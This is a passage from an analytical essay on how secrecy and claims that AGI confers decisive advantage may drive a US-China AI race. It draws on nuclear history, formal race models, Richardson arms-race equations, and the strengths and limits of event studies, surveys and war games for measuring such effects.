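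The clearest American response to a Chinese statement about AI was the commission that followed the 2017 plan. That response depended on Schmidt, who simplified the plan, used it to argue for research money and then helped write the commission's recommendations. Critics of AGI declarations expect Chinese advocates of a crash programme to use American statements in the same way. The American case shows that this can happen, at least in a country where companies lobby openly and a well-connected executive can chair a national commission. The foreign statement needn't be very threatening either, since the Chinese plan promised leadership in an industry and did not claim that AGI would let China rule anyone.

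## How secrecy feeds a race

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin urging him to start a project to build a nuclear bomb. Two years earlier Flerov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. When he later looked through American, British and German journals for new work on splitting uranium, he found none. He told Stalin about the missing articles, from which he had concluded that those countries were secretly working on a bomb. In another letter that year he warned a senior science official that the first state to build a nuclear bomb would be able to dictate its terms to the world.

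Flerov was right about Britain and the United States. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of research journals, to keep results with indirect military uses from the enemy. So little open research remained that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice. But he was mostly wrong about Germany, which had only a small research project even though its journals had gone quiet too.

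The silence also attracted spies. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes how Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the Soviet secret police, noticed the same gap in the journals and asked his officers abroad to find out where the uranium research was going on.

Accounts differ on how much Flerov's letter mattered. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Stalin promptly set up the programme Flerov asked for. Shamberg, who used Russian publications from after the Soviet collapse, thinks the letter only added to many intelligence reports. His version fits the dates better, since Stalin did not act until September.

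### From silence to a race

A secrecy spiral can begin when a government decides that a technology is a weapon. Its scientists stop publishing and have less contact with foreigners. A rival government then sees less of their work and has to guess about the rest. If it guesses that they are building the weapon, it hides its own research and speeds it up. The first government then sees less of the rival's work and can make the same guess.

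How much the rival should infer depends on how often silence has an innocent cause. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that the other side has a secret programme. A country with such a programme would go silent 90% of the time, and a country without one 30% of the time, perhaps because its scientists had moved to other war work. After the journals go quiet, the estimate should be:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

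Silence has therefore raised the estimate from 20% to 43%. If the articles had kept appearing, the estimate would have fallen to about 3%. A government that stops publication can no longer reassure others this way, even if it has nothing to hide.

Even a small suspicion can lead a government to race. In the game where racing alone has a payoff of 2.5, a government holds back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. A government that put the chance of its rival racing at 10% would hold back, but silence would raise its estimate to 25%, and it would race.

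A declaration makes the same silence more alarming. If American claims about AGI had already persuaded China there was a 40% chance of a secret American programme, silence would raise that estimate to 67%. Officials can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Flerov and Kvasnikov both reasoned from the same missing articles, so hearing from both should not have alarmed Stalin much more than hearing from one. If he had treated their warnings as independent, an estimate that began at 20% would have risen to 69%.

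If countries always hide military research, silence is equally likely with or without a programme, so the estimate stays at 20%. Planners still have to act, and they may prepare for the worst case. In 1952 the American physicist Edward Teller argued that the Soviet Union might be well ahead in developing a hydrogen bomb. Holloway notes that Americans assumed an all-out Soviet effort without any information about one. The Soviets were in fact working hard on the bomb.

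Other guesses were much worse. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that American intelligence estimated in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had only 30 of the M-4 bombers that worried the Americans. Secrecy at home can also make such mistakes slower to correct. An American intelligence estimate of June 1961 found only four long-range Soviet missiles, but it was classified above top secret, and the government did not publicly signal what it knew until October.

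Announcing restraint may not end the suspicion. In 1969 President Nixon said that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An accident in that programme released anthrax in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The treaty had no inspections that could have shown Soviet leaders that the Americans were complying.

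### When ignorance may be safer

A serious counterargument is that competitors take fewer risks when they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that harms everyone.

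The teams' enmity, which measures how much they mind losing, also varies between runs of the model. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and two teams know each other's capabilities. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8, because its rival could draw level only by abandoning safety completely, which would guarantee a disaster. But if the leader knows it is only 0.1 ahead, it has to cut its safety level to 0.1, and a disaster becomes 90% likely.

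The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When μ is larger, differences in capability matter more and cutting safety helps less, so the risk falls. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but it is hard to maintain because a laboratory that has built several generations of AI knows something about its own ability. More realistically, a laboratory can choose whether to hide its capability from a rival or reveal it. Hiding it is safer in the first row, makes no difference in the second and is more dangerous in the third, where the teams are less hostile.

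A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low, but it wins only if its rival is also weak. When every team's capability is public, even a very capable leader takes large risks if its rival is close behind.

These results depend on the team with the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, using a number called decisiveness to set how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 99% of the time if it is 10.

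Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing information about capabilities may show states that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut safety drastically to win. Public information is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in research almost guarantees victory. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker when a slower laboratory might still stumble on the right idea first.

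A decisive race in this sense differs from a decisive strategic advantage, because AGI could give its owner command over every rival even if luck largely determined who built it. A superweapon declaration is mainly a claim about the prize. It makes defeat look worse, so in these models it would act more like an increase in enmity. In the table, with μ at 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42% to 67% when everything is public, and it removes the benefit of openness.

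People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants competed for at least five rounds, choosing between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the riskier kind. This casts some doubt on the hope that a state will relax once it learns it is losing, though a game between two people leaves out most of what a government would consider. Secrecy could lead a government that is ahead to take the same risks if it wrongly believes it is behind.

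The models also assume that everyone is already racing, whereas Flerov was trying to find out whether other countries were racing at all. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. American officials could likewise see less reason to race if they had proof that China had no programme to reach AGI first, though proof that its best laboratory was three weeks behind could frighten them.

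Both models include only the risk of an accident with the technology, so they leave out preventive attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research by Bas and Coe which found that the estimated time until a weapon is finished predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. Secrecy makes that time harder to estimate. A government might wait because it thinks a hidden project has years to go, or attack because it wrongly thinks the project is nearly finished. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

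### Why governments still hide their work

Openness can help rivals develop the same technology. Two Soviet physicists calculated how much uranium a bomb needed with help from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in a public journal. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's interview with Holloway. After the war, the Soviet project also learned from the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of how it had built the bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. An AI laboratory that publishes a better training method may reassure its rivals about its intentions while helping them catch up.

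Weakness is another reason for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise research by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which states that others consider weak tend to arm in private to get better negotiating terms. Other researchers they cite find that states prefer to conceal their strength for this purpose even when doing so makes war more likely. China might therefore hide a lack of chips for the same reason it would hide a breakthrough, and American analysts would see the same secrecy in either case.

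Inspections can fail to stop an arms race because they reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an agreement lasts only if inspectors see enough to be sure that nobody is cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy to attack. If any inspection thorough enough to rule out cheating would also make a state too vulnerable, both sides will keep arming even though stopping would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War.

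A country can sometimes learn what it needs to know about a rival's weapons program without access to it. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in August 1949, but a new American system detected the radioactive debris, and Truman revealed the test three weeks later. Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret if the system had not been ready in time. Training an AI model leaves no such debris. A satellite can photograph the data centre, but the photograph won't show what the model can do.

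In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is especially hard to inspect because its military and civilian uses are closely connected. Nuclear weapons need unusual facilities that inspectors can watch while ignoring most of the economy. To be sure that nobody is using AI for a forbidden military purpose, inspectors might have to examine ordinary companies' computers and methods, which would expose commercial as well as military secrets.

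Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Inspectors could then learn about military systems without seeing everything else. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. The plan would work better for AI in drones and missiles than for AGI, because a company could build AGI for civilian customers and its government could put it to military use later. China would still want to know how close the civilian laboratories were to building AGI.

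### What the two countries have hidden

American companies restricted more of their best models in 2026, mainly because they feared misuse. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. In November, as Anthropic explained in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", it released one model in two forms. The public got Fable, with strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos. This kind of restriction conceals less than withholding the fission papers did, because a foreign government can test Fable and learn roughly what the underlying model can do.

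Models that companies use only internally are harder to judge. In October Anthropic published a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core of it. Outsiders could check the algorithm but not use the model. A company might keep such a model to itself out of commercial caution or because safety tests are unfinished, but a Chinese analyst could also suspect that Washington had asked the company to withhold it.

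That suspicion would have some basis, because the government did intervene in June. According to the Lawfare article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Export controls are meant to keep valuable technology from foreigners, so this episode comes closer to treating AI as a weapon than any company's own restriction does. But Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks later. The government probably would not have allowed them back on the market so soon if it thought they offered a decisive strategic advantage, so fear of misuse seems the better explanation.

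An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework". Officials may have wanted to protect companies' secrets, hide security weaknesses or avoid criticism at home. Whatever the reason, Chinese analysts can't tell whether the testers are looking mainly for dangers or for abilities the military could use. Publishing the purpose of the tests and the rules for delaying a model would partly clear this up without revealing the model or the test questions.

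China has put more of its restrictions on people and companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain executives to gain leverage in negotiations. They could have both fears without believing in AGI. But the advice reduces the informal contact through which an American researcher might learn that a Chinese laboratory has no plan to dominate the world.

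In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the American company Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. Manus, which makes AI agents that can do tasks such as booking flights, began in China and moved to Singapore. A desire to keep talent and technology under Chinese control is enough to explain the review, even if the government doesn't see AI agents as a superweapon. The United States has often examined foreign purchases of its own technology companies for similar reasons.

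Chinese companies are unusually open with their models. One of them, Moonshot, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model in the world that anyone can download. Americans can run such models on their own computers and measure their abilities, which is how Sebastian Raschka could estimate the gap between Chinese and American models. Soviet physicists had nothing as useful in 1942. The companies give models away mainly to win users, but this helps Americans estimate China's progress just as much as if the aim were to reassure Washington.

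An openly released model doesn't reveal what its developer is training next, how many chips it has or what the Chinese military is building separately. Still, a government running a secret national programme would probably want its best engineers to work on that programme and to keep their methods out of American hands. Regular releases of strong models are therefore some evidence against such a programme.

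If the releases stopped, some Americans would probably infer a secret programme, as Flerov did. But companies often stop giving products away because they want to charge for them. Suppose a Chinese company with no connection to a secret programme had a 70% chance of closing its models for commercial reasons, instead of the 30% in the wartime example. The end of the releases would then raise an American estimate of the chance of a secret programme from 20% to only 24%. Analysts who ignored the commercial motive and kept the 30% figure would arrive at 43%.

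## How to measure whether a framing changes a rival's policy

Nobody can observe what China would have done if Americans had made no declarations but otherwise acted the same way. Researchers have several ways to estimate it, all of them flawed.

### What a declaration could change

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his model of two countries arming against each other. If x is one country's effort and y is its rival's, the first country's effort changes at the rate:

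dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's effort, and g is a standing hostility that would lead it to arm even if the rival had nothing. The term with a slows the buildup, because a large effort exhausts the country. The rival's effort follows an equation of the same form.

If both countries have the same values of a, k and g, and a is larger than k, both efforts settle at g/(a − k). If k is as large as a, both efforts keep growing because each country responds to the other's increases.

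Suppose x and y are indexes of two governments' efforts on frontier AI, with time in years, and both start at a stable level of 10. The values are invented:

| | a | k | g | Level after two years | Stable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| **More hostility** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 11.6 | 15 |
| **More sensitivity** | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | 12.9 | 40 |
| **More tolerance of the burden** | 0.35 | 0.3 | 2 | 12.9 | 40 |

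Raising hostility by half lifts the stable level from 10 to 15, while raising sensitivity by half lifts it to 40, because each government then matches more of every increase it sees. An insult or a sanction would mainly add hostility. The claim that the first state to build AGI will dominate the rest would mainly raise sensitivity, because it gives Chinese leaders a reason to care more about every American advance.

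The figure of 40 holds only if both governments become more sensitive. If only China's k rises to 0.45, China settles at about 16.5 and the United States at 13.9. If only China's hostility rises to 3, they settle at about 13.1 and 11.9. Sensitivity still has a larger effect than hostility, but the difference is much smaller than when both governments change.

In the two-year column, the efforts that will end at 15 and 40 have reached only 11.6 and 12.9, and ordinary errors in estimating Chinese spending could hide that difference. This makes a quick answer hard to get, and "Situational Awareness" was only two and a half years old in December 2026.

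A government that comes to believe AGI is decisive might also tolerate a heavier burden, which would lower a. When the two sides are equal, only the difference between a and k affects the spending path, so lowering a has the same effect as raising the sensitivity k by the same amount. Spending figures alone couldn't show which had changed.

### Richardson's equations and real data

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew at an accelerating rate, as his equations allow. But Smith points out that spending could grow the same way if each country's arms industry pushed it up regardless of the other side, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Several of the Soviet projects that became part of the response to SDI began years before Reagan's speech, so it is easy to mistake existing work for a reaction.

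Later tests have mostly been disappointing. Smith finds only limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real rivalries. The equations fitted India and Pakistan fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries or alliances commonly said to have had arms races, and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was statistically independent. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) simulated extended versions of the model, and many of the simulations never stabilized.

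Dunne and Smith (2007) conclude in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* that the strength of such reactions is unlikely to stay constant. This is a serious problem for a study of declarations, which would have to distinguish a change in k caused by a speech from changes with other causes. They also warn against studying two countries in isolation, which matters here because American AI policy affects many governments besides China's.

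AGI might not fit the equations. Smith cites the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argue that the equations assume constant or declining returns to military effort. If a technology brings increasing returns, the leader pulls further ahead and the weaker side has reason to try something else, such as terrorism. A frightened Chinese government might similarly turn to sabotage while its spending on AI stayed flat, so a researcher who measured only spending would conclude that the declaration had no effect.

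### Before and after a declaration

An event study compares behaviour just before and just after a dated event. For American declarations, a researcher could check whether references to AGI in Chinese official documents, Chinese state funding for frontier AI, or the purchase notices published by Chinese military units changed after the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The researcher would also need to measure how Americans talk about AGI. CSET's *Mainframes* analyses how people frame AI competition and whether headlines about an "AI arms race" represent elite opinion. The same approach could distinguish claims that AGI will bring lasting dominance from ordinary boasting about market share, and show whether the dominance claims became more common or just more prominent. Such claims are harder to count in Chinese sources, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

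Event studies work well for share prices, which can react within minutes, but government plans take months or years to write. The month after a declaration is too short a window for the policy to change, and a two-year window will include dozens of other events.

Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" appeared within two weeks of the Anthropic researchers' extinction warning, Amodei's call for a speed limit and Xi's visit to Washington. If Chinese policy changed that autumn, an event study couldn't show which of these caused the change.

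New models also make it hard to isolate a framing's effect. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" American officials into opening a dialogue with China about AI guardrails. Crediting the dialogue to talk about superweapons would require showing that the model's hacking abilities alone wouldn't have worried the officials as much.

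Chip controls can also mislead researchers when China appears to be holding back. According to an analysis from Fudan University, American rules issued in January 2026 required that the US government receive part of the revenue from chip sales and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. This made China more worried about tampering and hidden backdoors. If China bought fewer chips after an American speech, the terms of sale might be the reason. The rules also weaken the inference that China limited its H200 imports because it wasn't in a hurry to reach AGI.

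A useful check is to repeat the analysis with dates on which no American said anything notable. If the analysis finds apparent responses in Chinese documents as often after those dates as after presidential speeches, it is picking up noise. Even if it passes, another event around the same time as a speech could still explain an apparent response.

### Comparison with another technology

A researcher can try to remove the effects of general trends by comparing AI with a technology that nobody calls a superweapon. This is known as a difference-in-differences design. Suppose Chinese state spending on frontier AI and on battery research, in billions of yuan, were as follows. All the numbers are invented:

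| | Two years before the declaration | Year of the declaration | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI** | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| **Batteries** | 10 | 20 | 30 |

After the declaration, AI spending rose by 30 and battery spending by 10. If AI would otherwise have grown by the same amount as batteries, the declaration added 20:

(70 − 40) − (30 − 20) = 20

But without the declaration, AI spending might have grown by the same percentage as battery spending. Battery spending rose by 50%, which would have taken AI spending from 40 to 60, so the declaration would have added only 10.

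The earlier figures suggest an even smaller effect. In the two years before the declaration, AI spending rose by 25 and battery spending by 10, a difference of 15. Afterwards, the difference was 20. If it would have stayed at 15 without the declaration, the declaration added 5.

A researcher can therefore get an answer of 20, 10 or 5 from the same six numbers, depending on what they assume would have happened otherwise. Even the 5 could be due to something else that affected AI but not batteries. Tighter chip controls, for example, might lead the government to spend more on AI while leaving battery research alone.

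Quantum computing would be a closer match, since the United States also restricts exports of quantum technology. But American officials talk about a quantum race too, so the comparison technology would also have been exposed to the framing being tested, though less strongly. The more a technology resembles AI, the more likely Americans are to have made similar claims about it.

The declaration could also affect the comparison technology directly. If Beijing responded by moving 3 billion yuan from batteries to AI, battery spending would have reached 33 billion without the declaration. Using that figure, the first calculation would give an effect of 17 billion instead of 20 billion.

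### Following a decision from the inside

Historians avoid some of these problems by reconstructing how officials reached a decision. The hydrogen bomb case is persuasive because the archives record Beria's months of inaction and his sudden change after Truman's announcement, details that statistics on Soviet spending could not have shown.

A similar study of China would look for drafts of a plan written before and after an American declaration, or for a budget request that officials first rejected and later approved. An official who changed sides and gave the declaration as the reason would also be useful evidence. A memo that only quoted Trump would be much weaker evidence, because its author might have wanted the money for years and added the quotation to make the request look urgent.

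Even with public records, it can be hard to tell whether the race changed a politician's position or gave him an argument for one he already held. Abiri documents Senator Ted Cruz's announcement of a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", in which Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The announcement shows that Cruz used the race as an argument against regulation. To show that the race changed his position, a researcher would need evidence that he would otherwise have supported the rules.

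Interviews can fill some of the gaps, as they did for Transformer's account of how the race story spread in Washington. But people remember their own motives selectively. A Chinese official might blame American rhetoric for a decision driven by profits or rivalry between ministries, or might not feel free to describe the decision at all. Beijing's archives on AI policy may stay closed for decades.

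Informed people in China say that the framing has an effect. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that talk of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship. This is plausible, and Xiao is closer to the Chinese debate than most Western writers. But to test it, we would need to know what Chinese policymakers believed before the race talk began, and whether those who heard more of it changed their minds more.

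### What survey experiments have found

An experiment can separate words from other events by giving people different texts at random. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried this on 2,000 American adults, as GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports. (GovAI was then a research programme at Oxford.)

All four groups read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The first group read nothing more. The second also read a nationalist message, including a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project and warned that China was on a path to "getting there first". The third also read that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, with a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war. The fourth read the same description of possible accidents, but with Stephen Hawking's more balanced view that AI could be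 disastrous or could benefit the world.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The figures below come from GovAI's *Appendix B*. The remaining participants were neutral or unsure.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
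|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra message** | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| **Nationalist** | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| **Risk of war** | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| **Common humanity** | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message, which came closest to a superweapon declaration, did not increase support for military investment. Only the warning about war had a statistically clear effect, which was to reduce support. GovAI reports a 27% reduction, but this must be a relative change in the average score, because the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The fourth group read the same account of the dangers, and its support didn't fall. The effect of the war warning may therefore have depended on Musk's dramatic quotation, or it may be less reliable than it looks.

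Two limitations weaken the experiment as evidence against the power of race talk. All four groups had already read that an arms race was beginning, so it did not test what happens when people hear about a race for the first time. Each group also had only about 500 people, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least six percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a rise of a few points in support caused by the nationalist message.

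It also tested how Americans react to a message about China, whereas the critics' main claim is about how Chinese leaders react to messages from Americans. Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey people in China later. The experiments on provocation and on taking a rival's perspective included Chinese participants, but they were not responding to claims about AGI.

### Later surveys

Most later surveys measured opinions without testing what had shaped them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025, before the AI Action Plan, rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults considered US leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% somewhat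 important.

The two surveys can't show whether a year of talk about dominance changed Americans' support for the race, because they asked different questions on different scales. Comparing the 72% with the 43% would suggest that support fell, but adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers raises the 43% to 77%, which would suggest a slight rise.

Even a real change would have several possible causes. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Those who thought China was ahead may have got that idea from politicians warning about China, from news about DeepSeek or from using Chinese apps.

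Some newer research varies the wording or the policy that people consider. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked some questions in several ways and found that support for AI oversight persisted. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people prefer rules that put safety before innovation, and rules written by governments rather than companies. Neither study shows what happens when people hear that AGI will let one country dominate the others.

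For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to what the researchers expected, perhaps because some of them saw it as a necessary defence against a dangerous technology. The survey measured beliefs that people already held, so something else, such as a general sense that the world is dangerous, could explain both the fear and the support. The result therefore may not conflict with Zhang and Dafoe's finding that a warning about war reduced support.

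Researchers can also run experiments in China. Schweinberger (2022) used parallel survey experiments in both countries to study how the changing balance of power affects support for trade. A study of AGI could use the same approach, and could give each Chinese participant one of four news reports:

| | No declaration | With a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **No new American project** | Ordinary AI news | An official says the first state to reach AGI will dominate |
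| **New American project** | The government funds a huge data centre | The government funds it and says the winner will dominate |

Participants would say whether China should spend more, restrict publication, prepare sabotage or seek talks, since a declaration might affect one of these and not the others. Comparing their answers across the columns would show the effect of the declaration, and across the rows the effect of the project. The study could also test whether the declaration matters more when there is a project behind it.

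The best participants would be officials, military planners and the academics who advise them, but few would take part and some would give whatever answer seemed safest. Students are easier to reach. In a *Survey* of elite Chinese students, 60.7% said that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Some of those students may one day make policy, but their views could change before then.

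Public opinion is a poor measure of policy in either country. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports an American poll in which guardrails for AI had more support than leading China in technology. A coalition of artists' groups that wants such guardrails commissioned the poll. Even if the poll is accurate, the public's preference did not stop the Trump administration from declaring that its goal was to win the race. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so they have even more freedom to ignore public opinion.

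### War games

War games let people make a series of decisions and respond to each other, which a survey can't do. In the game Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the United States, China and other participants in a race to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what the game's facilitators have seen over several years.

Even when players made AI safe, the game often ended badly because states that were behind started conflicts to stop a rival from locking in its dominance and values. Running the game made the facilitators much more worried that fears about AI could lead to war. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States.

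These results fit the theory of preventive war and suggest that belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous. They don't show what a declaration adds, because the players knew the game was about an AI race and so already had the framing. The players' idea of how China behaves may also have come from the same Western debates that the researcher is trying to test.

A better experiment would run one scenario many times and add an American declaration to half the games at random, with Chinese experts playing China. It would need a lot of games, because if players started a conflict in 12 of 20 games with the declaration and 8 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance. Unlike real leaders, players also don't risk losing a country when they start a war.

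### Evidence about Chinese policy

None of these studies identifies the effect of an American declaration on Chinese policy. The survey experiments measure what members of the public say they want, the war games show what players do in an imaginary crisis, and the accounts of Chinese and American politics can't separate the effect of the declarations from that of the controls and new models that came with them. All of them could have missed a large effect, but no existing measurement justifies attributing a particular share of China's AI spending to the declarations.

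A future study would be more convincing if it tested predictions published before the next major declaration. Critics of the superweapon framing and people who think China would race anyway could each say which Chinese decisions they expect to change and by what date. They might disagree about whether China would name human-level AI as a national goal within two years, or stop its leading companies from releasing their models. They would also have to agree in advance on how to treat a new round of chip controls, so that neither side could use it to explain away a failed prediction.
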